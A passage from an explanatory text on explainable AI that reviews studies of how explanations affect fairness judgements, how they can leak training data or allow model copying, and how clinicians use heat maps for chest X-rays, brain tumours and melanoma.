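Amsterdam's data team and the journalists could look for unfairness by comparing thousands of decisions, but a caseworker sees one application at a time and would have to notice unfairness from its explanation. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people can use explanations this way.

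Researchers asked 600 lay people to read 14 short online biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography. One third of the participants saw only the recommendations. Another third also saw highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". The rest saw the recommendations with highlights on words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband". The highlights came from two real models, one trained only on job-related words and the other only on gendered ones. The researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer.

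The AI was right about eight biographies and wrong about six. All six mistakes followed gender stereotypes. It labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer, so they had a reason to look for these mistakes.

Highlights did not make people more accurate. People were right 59.5% of the time without highlights, 56.9% with job-related ones and 58.0% with gendered ones, differences small enough to be due to chance. The AI alone would have scored 57.1%. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often with gendered highlights than with job-related ones, but they rejected more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. For example, when the AI called a woman a teacher, people who saw gendered highlights were more likely to disagree,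 whether or not she was one.

This behaviour still made the outcomes more equal. Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of male professors. Gendered highlights cut this gap from about 19 percentage points to 9.7. Job-related highlights widened it, because people accepted more of the stereotyped recommendations. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that the gap shrank because people made different mistakes, not because they got better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

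The choice of biographies allowed this kind of fairness with unusually little loss of accuracy. Of the twelve recommendations that matched a stereotype, six were wrong, so overriding some of them at random would, on average, have left a person's accuracy unchanged. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, rejecting whatever looked sexist would have replaced many more correct answers than wrong ones. On the other hand, a model that really relied on "she" and "husband" would probably make more mistakes than one that relied on job-related words, so distrusting it would often be sensible. The experiment removed this benefit of distrust by giving both models the same answers.

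Participants rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 when the highlighted words were job-related and 2.54 when they were gendered, even though the recommendations were identical. Those who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest. Neither group was better at choosing which ones to override. A company that wanted people to accept biased recommendations could therefore benefit from highlighting job-related words.

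### Protected attributes and proxies

Anti-discrimination law restricts decisions based on protected attributes such as sex and ethnic origin. An explanation that cites one of these gives the user an obvious reason for suspicion. A proxy, which is a feature correlated with a protected attribute, is harder to notice. The gendered words in the biography experiment included "dance" and "engineering", which are relevant to a person's work but also help to predict their gender. Smart Check used no protected attributes, so its explanations would not have given users that obvious reason for suspicion.

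*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared models that used a protected attribute directly with models that used a proxy for it. Explanations helped people notice bias only when the model used the attribute directly. In both cases, explanations made the outcomes for men and women less equal, so noticing the bias was evidently not enough to make people correct it.

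People also need to consider the input unfair. *Explaining Models* (2019) found that explanations showing how sensitive the output was to a feature best exposed that feature's unequal effects, but only to people who already thought using it was unfair. A caseworker who thinks it reasonable to count someone's addresses would see nothing wrong with an explanation that cites them.

One possible remedy is to tell users about the model's record with different groups rather than leave them to infer it from individual cases. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people in the United States, who made parole decisions based on real criminal records. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was between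 ethnic groups and how much each input contributed. The researchers had generated both the recommendations and the bias figures artificially.

The researchers measured the gap between the shares of Black and white candidates that each participant denied parole. It averaged 27 percentage points when participants decided alone, 19 when they saw recommendations and 14 when they also saw the charts. The gap between men and women also fell, from 23 to 19 to 12 points. Accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions.

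The gaps would have shrunk anyway as the number of decisions rose, because chance differences even out. A participant who tossed a fair coin for every candidate would show an average racial gap of 27 points over 8 decisions, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant problem of this kind. Real participants were not tossing coins, so the charts may have had some effect, but the racial gaps are almost exactly what chance alone would produce. Giving people the same number of cases in each condition would have avoided the problem.

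## Security and what explanations reveal about training data

Amsterdam gave journalists the code of its welfare model but ran their tests for them on the city's data, so they could look for faults without taking away anyone's records. Explanations do not always separate finding faults from revealing data, so security in XAI has two meanings. It can mean using explanations to find faults in a system. For example, a developer who sees that a model for predicting hospital readmissions relies heavily on the hospital's identification number has good reason to doubt that it will work at a new hospital. Security can also mean protecting information, because explanations can leak details about the model, the people whose records trained it, or the person whose case they explain.

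*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Thirteen examine attempts to copy a model, nine examine attempts to find out whose records it was trained on, and four examine attempts to reconstruct someone's data (one study covers two of these).

### Finding out whose records trained a model

In *membership inference*, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to work out whether it was in the model's training data. This can reveal sensitive information that the record doesn't contain. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, to predict which of them will return within a month. The diagnosis is not an input, because every patient has it. An insurer that knows a customer's age, weight and routine blood results could use membership inference to learn that the customer has HIV, although none of those facts shows it.

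Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether feature attributions make this easier. They mainly studied *gradients*, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Training tends to make a model confident about the cases it learns from, so small changes to their inputs make little difference to the output and their attributions are close to zero. Cases near the boundary between two answers, which are more often new to the model, have larger and more varied attributions.

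A small invented model shows the size of the effect. It adds up three inputs with weights 3, −1 and 1 and converts the total into a probability *p*, using the same formula as Smart Check. The gradient for each input is then *p*(1 − *p*) times its weight. For a patient with *p* = 0.99, the attributions are about 0.03, −0.01 and 0.01. For one with *p* = 0.60, they are 0.72, −0.24 and 0.24. Shokri and colleagues measured the spread of the attributions by

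$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2$$

where *φᵢ* is the attribution for input *i* and the bar marks the average. The spread is 0.0008 for the first patient and 0.46 for the second. An attacker would guess that people with a spread below some threshold were in the training data, and could choose the threshold by experimenting on similar models.

The researchers ran 100 attacks on each of six datasets. Half of the candidates were in the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

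| Dataset and task | Model's accuracy on training data | Model's accuracy on new data | Attack using gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase: type of shopper | 100% | 75% | Worked |
| Texas: main procedure in a hospital stay | 98% | 52% | Worked |
| CIFAR-100: object in a picture | 97% | 29% | Failed |
| CIFAR-10: object in a picture | 93% | 53% | Failed |
| Hospital: readmission of diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | Failed |
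| Adult: income above $50,000 | 85% | 85% | Failed |

The Hospital and Adult models did about as well on new people as on those in their training data, so they had memorised little that an attacker could detect. The image models had memorised a lot, but their gradients varied too much from one image to another for the attack to work.

It is less clear how much the explanations added. In the invented model, anyone who saw the probabilities 0.99 and 0.60 could make the same guess without any attributions. Shokri and colleagues found that combining several kinds of information worked no better than using the best one alone. The explanation matters most when a service gives its answer without a probability.

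Attacks on LIME explanations did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues suspected this was because LIME queries the model about altered, unrealistic cases. They considered this a flaw in the explanations, because if a model has memorised people's data, its explanations should reflect that.

Later attacks were more successful. Oksuz and colleagues describe one by Liu and colleagues that worked on images with seven attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP. It identified 2.2 to 3.7% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. However, a version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement.

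How much those small percentages matter depends on who is being tested. Suppose an insurer checks 10,000 customers, 100 of whom were in the HIV model's training data. If its attack identifies 3% of these members and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag three members and about ten other people. A flagged customer would have a 23% chance of being a member, compared with 1% before the attack. If half the customers were members, as in the experiments, 97% of the flags would be right.

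Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, tested 15 explanation methods on image datasets and report up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work. Their attack had considerable advantages, though. They trained it on part of the real training set and on non-members from a different source, so it may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. When they used a more conventional set-up, the attack identified between 0.07% and 0.52% of members at the 0.1% error rate, where guessing would identify 0.1%.

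Counterfactuals can also reveal whether a record was in the training data, but not consistently. In *Explanations Leak* (2026), Oksuz and colleagues report that counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58% to 77% on brain-wave recordings. In an earlier experiment on other data, the attack's accuracy was close to that of guessing in several settings.

### Explanations that show other people's records

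Some example-based explanations show the training records that most influenced a prediction. The method Shokri and colleagues tested measures a record's influence by how much the model's error on the case being explained would change if developers retrained the model without that record. Anyone who requests such an explanation receives other people's records, even with no prior knowledge of those people.

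These explanations also make membership inference easy. A person's own record often strongly influences the prediction about them. If it appears in the explanation, the attacker knows for certain that it was in the training data. The researchers trained simple models on 2,000 records each from the Hospital and Adult datasets and showed the five most influential records for each prediction. The explanations included the person's own record for 63% of people in the Hospital data and 21% in the Adult data. All the Hospital patients had diabetes, so confirming that someone was in the dataset would also confirm the diagnosis. Gradients had revealed nothing about these patients, although the researchers had tested gradients on a different type of model.

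An attacker can also try to recover the whole training set. One method recovered 1,790 of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, but only about 4% of the records in the Hospital dataset and 5% of those in the Adult dataset.

People with unusual records were generally the most exposed. Children under ten made up only 0.2% of the Hospital data, or about four in each sample of 2,000, and all of them appeared in their own explanations. In the Adult data, 40% of Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders appeared in theirs, compared with 16% of Black people and 1% of people under 20. Shokri and colleagues point out that almost nobody under 20 earned more than $50,000, which made their incomes easy to predict. The risk therefore seems to depend on how hard a person is to predict from other people's records, not simply on belonging to a small group.

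An explanation of a decision can reveal private information about the person it concerns, even if they were never in the training data. In the simple credit score, the attributions were −10 for income and −60 for missed payments. Anyone who knew these values and the lender's formula could work out that the applicant earned 35 and had missed two payments. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that approximately recover such inputs from Shapley values, including attacks on commercial services from Google and Microsoft. An applicant who posts an explanation online to complain about a refusal might therefore disclose more than they intended.

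### Copying a model

Someone who queries a model enough times can use its answers to train a copy that behaves much like the original. Explanations can reduce the number of queries needed because each one gives more information than a yes or no. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment on handwritten digits in which a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only answers. Counterfactuals help because they show where the model's answer changes. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) demonstrates that counterfactuals allow efficient copying of models built from decision trees.

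The benefit is often smaller. In another experiment in the review, copies trained with explanations were 1 to 9 percentage points more accurate than copies trained without them, depending on the pictures. Copying mainly harms the owner, who may regard the model as a trade secret, but it can also harm the people in the training data. An attacker with a good copy can use it to prepare other attacks without the owner noticing.

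### Defences and what they cost

*Differential privacy* is the main defence with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise so that one person's record can only slightly change the chance of any given result. For every set *S* of possible explanations,

$$\Pr[\phi\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\phi'\in S]+\delta$$

where *φ* is the explanation computed with the person's record and *φ′* the one computed without it, or the other way round. Smaller values of *ε* and *δ* give more privacy. If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is negligible, no explanation is more than about 11% likelier with the record than without it.

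The guarantee weakens as people request more explanations. By the simplest accounting, ten explanations at *ε* = 0.1 add up to a total of 1, which allows a difference of up to a factor of 2.7. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, reduce this total by reusing earlier explanations for similar cases. At *ε* = 0.1, their method picked out much the same words in film reviews as LIME did, but they had about 8.8 million reviews. The noise their basic method needs is inversely proportional to the number of records, so with other settings equal, a hospital with 2,000 patients would need about 4,400 times as much.

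Developers can instead add noise while training the model. In their research review, *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) report that this can make the model less accurate and its explanations less faithful, and that the damage can be worse for minority groups. Some of the people who most need protection may therefore get the worst explanations. The damage varies, however. Researchers have built privacy-protecting versions of the explainable boosting machine, the type of model Amsterdam used, with good accuracy. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), faithfulness scores mostly stayed stable when the researchers added privacy protection.

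Oksuz and colleagues note that private training protects the people in the training data, but does not prevent others from copying the model or working out an applicant's income from an explanation.

A simpler defence is to give coarser explanations. The lender could tell the applicant that missed payments counted most, without giving −60, much as American refusal notices do. This would hide the exact income, but the applicant could no longer tell whether income had mattered almost as much or hardly at all. Ben Hmida and colleagues capped extreme attributions, set small ones to zero and added noise, or adjusted the explanation method's settings. These changes cut membership leakage by 46.5 to 95% and reduced usefulness by no more than 3.3% on average. However, they measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that was the same for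 everyone would get a perfect score, so the 3.3% figure is weak evidence that the explanations stayed faithful.

Limiting the number of queries slows copying without making the explanations less faithful. However, attackers can spread their queries over several accounts, and the limit does nothing about explanations that someone steals or shares. It also obstructs honest testers, who may need thousands of explanations to find a rare fault.

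### When the explanation changes but the decision does not

Noise also makes explanations less stable. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that an explanation method with differential privacy gives a different explanation each time it is run on the same input. An applicant who asked a bank twice why it had refused a loan could receive two different answers.

Explanations can be unstable without any added noise. Ben Hmida and colleagues measure this as the largest change in the explanation *E* that a small change *d* in the input *x* can produce:

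$$\max_{\lVert d\rVert\le r}\lVert E(x+d)-E(x)\rVert$$

where *r* limits the size of the change. The credit score with the 20-point joint penalty for an income below 40 and a missed payment provides an example. An applicant with an income of exactly 40 and two missed payments scores 540, and the Shapley values are 0 for income and −60 for missed payments. If the income is 39.9 instead, the score is 519.8 and the values are −10.2 and −70. The lender refuses both applications, but income has gone from irrelevant to a noticeable part of the reason.

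Both explanations are faithful, and the sudden change correctly points to a questionable rule in the formula. With a black box, it is harder to tell whether a change reflects the model or only the explanation method. A developer might then waste time on a fault that does not exist, or dismiss a real one as noise. Averaging explanations across many similar cases would make them more stable, but could hide the lender's abrupt penalty at 40.

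### Deciding who sees what

Details that help a tester find faults can also help an attacker, so it is hard to write one explanation that is both safe to publish and detailed enough for an audit. One answer is tiered access, which gives people the information they need for their role. The CJEU's approach to trade secrets is similar, since the authority or court can see material that the applicant cannot.

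A refused applicant could receive their own data, the main reasons and a counterfactual, but no other customers' records. A loan officer deciding whether to follow the software's advice needs more detail about the case, and perhaps past cases with identifying information removed. Allana and colleagues suggest that developers investigate errors using made-up cases that resemble real ones, so they do not need to see customers' explanations. A company that withholds something could mark the gap and explain why, as *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes.

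Regulators and auditors need the most access. Explanations alone are not enough, because a model's owner can produce ones that mislead an auditor. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that auditors need the code, data and implementation details to check a system properly. They would also make companies publish error rates for different groups, which they say raises no legitimate concern about trade secrets or about applicants gaming the system. Such figures revealed the disparities in Amsterdam, so some of the most useful information about fairness is also among the safest to release, at least for groups large enough that individuals can't be identified.

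Tiered access does not prevent leaks by people allowed to see the details, and it leaves applicants dependent on a regulator that may never look at their case. Companies also have an interest in keeping the lower tiers as uninformative as possible, so Cofone and Strandburg would not let them choose how much to disclose. If the published error rates differed strongly between groups, the company would have to justify the difference or disclose more.

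## Chest X-ray heat maps and a deliberately biased model

A developer can use explanations to check a model for faults before anyone relies on it. Doctors would have to spot the same faults during ordinary work, one patient at a time, and US regulators have hoped that explanations would let them. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomized trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. They built models with known faults, showed clinicians heat maps that pointed to those faults, and measured how much the faulty advice made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate.

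The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read vignettes (short case descriptions) about patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs can no longer keep up with the body's needs. Each vignette gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants then judged how likely each of three conditions was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

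Everyone assessed the first two patients without AI. For the next six, a model scored each condition from 0 to 100. The model was a standard one for three of these patients and a biased one for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 people to see heat maps with the scores and 231 to see only the scores.

The trial's registration, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. Each participant saw one of them. The first always gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over. The second always gave a high heart failure score to patients with a body mass index of at least 30, the usual threshold for obesity. The third gave a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each model gave the standard scores for the other two conditions.

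The heat maps revealed these faults, at least to someone who knew what to look for. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two of them. The standard model's heat map for a patient with pneumonia coloured part of a lung, while the biased model's heat map for a patient without pneumonia coloured bones outside the lungs. The researchers had trained the biased model to predict age, and low bone density is a sign of age, but they presented its output as a pneumonia score. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the heat map in the heart-failure version highlighted body fat.

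### What the heat maps changed

Without AI, clinicians made the right assessment 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with each kind of advice, and gives 95% confidence intervals.

| | Scores only | Scores and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

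The Hospitalist reports that the biased models mainly reduced specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. Clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients did not have, which makes sense because the biased models' scores were always too high.

A heat map centred on the bones shows that the score carries little information about the lungs. It does not rule out pneumonia, since many 85-year-olds do have it. A clinician who understood this would ignore the score and diagnose unaided, with an accuracy of about 73%. Heat maps could therefore have recovered at most about 11 percentage points of accuracy. They recovered an estimated 2.3, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2.

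This interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes a recovery of 7.2 points, almost two thirds of the drop caused by the biased model, so the trial does not show that heat maps are useless against such a model. A full recovery is very unlikely, though, because clinicians who saw the heat maps were still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the interval for that loss is far from zero.

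The researchers had predicted only a partial recovery, according to another copy of the registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*. The trial neither confirmed nor refuted this prediction. If the true benefit were 2.3 points, a trial with this precision would reach statistical significance only about 15% of the time. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 7 points. A benefit that large is only just compatible with the results, so a hospital still can't count on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model.

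The trial also provides little evidence that explanations make bad advice more persuasive. Heat maps seem to have helped slightly with the biased model, and at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval they lowered accuracy by only another 2.7 points. Their apparent benefit with the standard model, 1.5 points, is small compared with the uncertainty in the two figures used to calculate it.

### Why clinicians might have missed the warning

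Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the problem, because the heat maps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the condition. But Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. Someone who does not know this has little reason to treat a heat map that highlights the collarbone as a warning. Even a clinician who realised that the model was responding to body fat might have thought this reasonable, since obesity raises the risk of heart failure.

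The result could be better or worse in a hospital than in a web survey. Participants could not examine the patient, order another test or ask a radiologist, and their mistakes harmed no patients. They saw a biased model only three times, whereas a doctor who used one for months might notice that it gave every patient over 80 a high pneumonia score. But a faulty model in a real hospital would probably use a mixture of relevant and irrelevant cues, so its heat maps would be harder to interpret. The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and specialists such as radiologists might have understood the heat maps better.

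The two vignettes without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparisons with that baseline, but not the comparison between people who saw heat maps and people who didn't.

### How Grad-CAM colours an X-ray

According to BiotechHunter's copy of the registration, the trial used Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) and showed a heat map whenever a score was above 50. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced this method in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model. Such a network applies many small filters to an image, layer after layer. Each filter in the last layer responds to some pattern and produces a *feature map*, a coarse grid of numbers that shows how strongly the pattern appears in each place. The network learns these patterns during training, so they don't have names such as "fluid" or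 "rib".

To explain a pneumonia score, the software calculates how much the score would change if each number in a feature map increased slightly. These are gradients, as in the privacy attacks, but for numbers inside the network instead of its inputs. The software averages them to get one weight for each feature map:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

*yᶜ* is the score for condition *c*, *Aᵏᵢⱼ* is the number in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, and *Z* is the number of cells in the grid. For a grid of four cells with gradients of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the weight would be 0.5.

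The software then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Finally, it enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and lays it on top in colour.

Suppose one cell has a value of 4 for a pattern with weight 0.5 and a value of 2 for a pattern with weight −0.25. Its total is (4 × 0.5) + (2 × −0.25) = 1.5, so the heat map colours that part of the X-ray.

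The total does not show which patterns produced it. Suppose cloudy lung tissue raised the score in this example. A different network could reach the same 1.5 in the same cell by detecting thin ribs, with a value of 3 and a weight of 0.5. One network would be detecting a sign of disease and the other a sign of age, but their heat maps would look identical in that cell. A heat map can therefore show where the model found something that raised the score without showing what it found.

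Removing negative totals also makes a region that strongly lowered the pneumonia score look the same as one that had no effect, so a doctor cannot see the evidence against the diagnosis.

The grid is also coarse, with 14 rows and 14 columns in two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues discuss. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would be 2.5 cm wide, enough to include a rib and the lung behind it. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Grad-CAM easily locates the cat, but it is unclear from the heat map why the network classifies the animal as a "tiger cat".

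They solved this by combining Grad-CAM with *guided backpropagation*, which traces the score back to individual pixels and discards negative gradients along the way. The combined method, Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the cat's stripes and pointed ears. Selvaraju and colleagues report that it helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made the same predictions.

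### Testing whether heat maps are faithful

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that the more detailed heat maps were the more suspect ones. They replaced a network's learned parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards, and recomputed the heat maps as they went. A heat map that hardly changes while the network loses everything it has learned cannot be explaining what the network learned.

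They also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, which is like assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random, and compared the heat maps with those from properly trained networks. If a heat map stayed the same, it would reveal nothing about the connection between a scan and its diagnosis.

Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their heat maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the model's parameters, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model. Some other methods still showed a bird's outline after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but their maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for or against the prediction. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily think the explanation was still sound.

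Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the results depended on the choice of images. If a picture shows one handwritten digit on a blank background, even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, as a trained network should. Similar heat maps therefore do not prove that the method is bad. They designed tasks in which trained and untrained networks should respond to different things. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the correct photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one.

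This restores some of guided backpropagation's credibility, but it also makes the test less useful. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that a carefully designed version may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between existing methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the original approach to a newer type of image network. Passing the test shows that a heat map depends on the model, but not that the coloured regions were the ones that mattered most.

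Radiologists can also assess heat maps by judging whether the maps highlight the right place. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one, ten radiologists rated heat maps for prostate lesions poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong locations. That is a good reason not to use them to find lesions, but they may still show accurately which parts of the image the model used. The biased pneumonia model's heat map also marked the wrong place, which correctly exposed the model's fault.

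Jabbour and colleagues trained their biased pneumonia model to predict age, so they knew what it had learned. Its heat map highlighted bones, as a faithful heat map should. Unfaithful heat maps alone are therefore unlikely to explain clinicians' failure to recover. Ud Din and colleagues describe a mammography experiment that supports this conclusion. Researchers drew the heat maps by hand, so the quality of a heat-map algorithm could not affect the result. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, the heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong advice, with or without additional numerical information.

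### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues measured what heat maps add once a doctor has seen the AI's prediction. They recruited 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of whom were residents, and asked each to read 25 brain scans and decide whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive type of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, the doctors gave their own answer, could change it after seeing the AI's, and could change it again after seeing a heat map.

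The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans. Its heat maps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the results for many slightly noisy copies of a scan. The researchers chose SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it performed best on a test of faithfulness.

The doctors' average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% with heat maps as well. The predictions made a statistically significant difference, but the heat maps did not. The paper's counts also show what happened when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

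| | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors right when the AI was right (of 670) | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Doctors right when the AI was wrong (of 89) | 50 | 42 | 43 |

(The totals imply slightly lower accuracy with AI than the averages do, because the averages give equal weight to six doctors who stopped early.)

Seeing the predictions led the doctors to correct 36 mistakes and make eight new ones. After seeing the heat maps, they changed only 13 of 759 decisions, nine correctly and four wrongly. The error recovery rate was 47% before they saw the heat maps and 48% afterwards. But this is weak evidence about error recovery in general, because all 89 wrong predictions came from the same three scans, and the researchers raise a problem with the recorded diagnosis for one of those scans. The study also had no separate group that reconsidered its answers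 without a heat map, so some of the 13 changes might have happened anyway.

The doctors' trust in the AI rose when they learned how accurate it was, but not when they used its heat maps. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust rose from 5.3 to 6.7 after they saw its test results, and was 6.6 after they had worked through the scans. About two thirds of the doctors wanted an explanation for fewer than 30% of the scans. The doctors were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the AI, which is when a useful explanation would matter most.

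Jin and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to the heat maps' lack of explicit reasons and descriptions of clinical features. A doctor who disagreed with the AI could see where it had found its evidence but not what that evidence was. A sensible-looking heat map was also not a reliable sign of a correct prediction. On average, the doctors rated the heat map for one correct prediction 3.1 out of 10 for agreement with their own judgement, and the heat map for one wrong prediction 4.1. Explanations that name clinical features might work better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, such explanations raised 76 dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 points over predictions alone.

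At least one heat-map experiment, the lung-lesion experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, had a more encouraging result. Ud Din and colleagues count 23 of 34 studies as showing that explanations improved clinicians' decisions. However, they include Jin and colleagues' study among the 23 and cite the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, although most of it came from the predictions rather than the explanations. Only six of the studies they reviewed explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice, and two of those found that they did. Both presented advice in specially designed ways, such as giving the case for and against a diagnosis.

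Another approach is to stop some of the bad advice from reaching clinicians. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians by withholding predictions that were likely to do harm. This reduced the harm overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition that is present. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, with some deliberate mistakes to make the selection more realistic. A hospital would need to identify unreliable predictions before knowing the diagnosis.

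## Explanations in clinicians' own terms for melanoma and fetal age

Heat maps may help doctors so little because they show only where the AI found its evidence. If so, explanations that name the signs doctors already look for should work better. Dermatologists are a good group to test this on because they have established lists of visual features that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole (a nevus).

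Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describe how a heat map can mislead a dermatologist. If it colours the lower left of a mole, the dermatologist may find a suspicious feature there, assume that the AI responded to it, and treat this as confirmation. But the AI may have responded to something else in the same area, such as a surgeon's pen mark.

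### Naming and locating the signs of melanoma

Chanda and colleagues compiled a list of features such as "grey patterns" and "white lines or white structureless area". Fourteen dermatologists applied it to 3,611 magnified photographs of melanomas and nevi. For each image, they knew the diagnosis from a biopsy, chose the features that justified it, and outlined them. The researchers then trained a neural network to detect the features instead of the disease. A fixed rule sets the diagnosis to melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma features and to nevus otherwise.

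The training also rewarded the network for using the right part of the image. For each feature, the software compared the network's Grad-CAM heat map with the dermatologists' outline. In simplified form, it measured their overlap as

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

where *A* is the area the heat map highlights and *B* is the outlined area. If the heat map covers 100 pixels, the outline covers 60 and they share 40, the overlap is 80/160, or 0.5. Identical areas score 1.

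A dermatologist using the system sees its diagnosis, the name of each feature it detected, and a thin outline around the region that most influenced the detection. The text also indicates whether the evidence for a feature is strong or weak. The researchers chose outlines because the dermatologists who advised them complained that coloured heat maps hid the mole.

The named features determine the diagnosis, because the rule uses nothing else. It is still unclear how the network detects each feature, and it might report "grey patterns" because of something that tends to accompany them. The system had a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% for a similar network trained directly on the diagnoses. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of melanomas and of nevi that a person or system identifies correctly.) This supports Rudin's view that interpretability need not reduce accuracy,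 even for images, where she thought interpretability was hardest to achieve.

However, dermatologists do not all use these terms in the same way. Before seeing any AI output, participants in the experiment named the features they could see. The same overlap formula, applied to lists of features instead of areas, gave an average of 0.28 for two clinicians looking at the same image and 0.27 for a clinician and the AI. Two people who each name two features and have one in common would score 0.5. Agreement was therefore low, and about the same between clinicians and the AI as among clinicians.

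One of the annotators, a dermatologist, had labelled most of the nevi "melanoma simulator", and the system learned to give that label as its most common reason for diagnosing a nevus. Many participants did not accept it as a reason.

### Two experiments with dermatologists

In the 2024 experiment, 116 clinicians, almost all of them dermatologists, diagnosed the same images in up to three rounds at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the AI's diagnoses in the second, and also saw its explanations in the third. The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), omitted the first round and tracked participants' eye movements.

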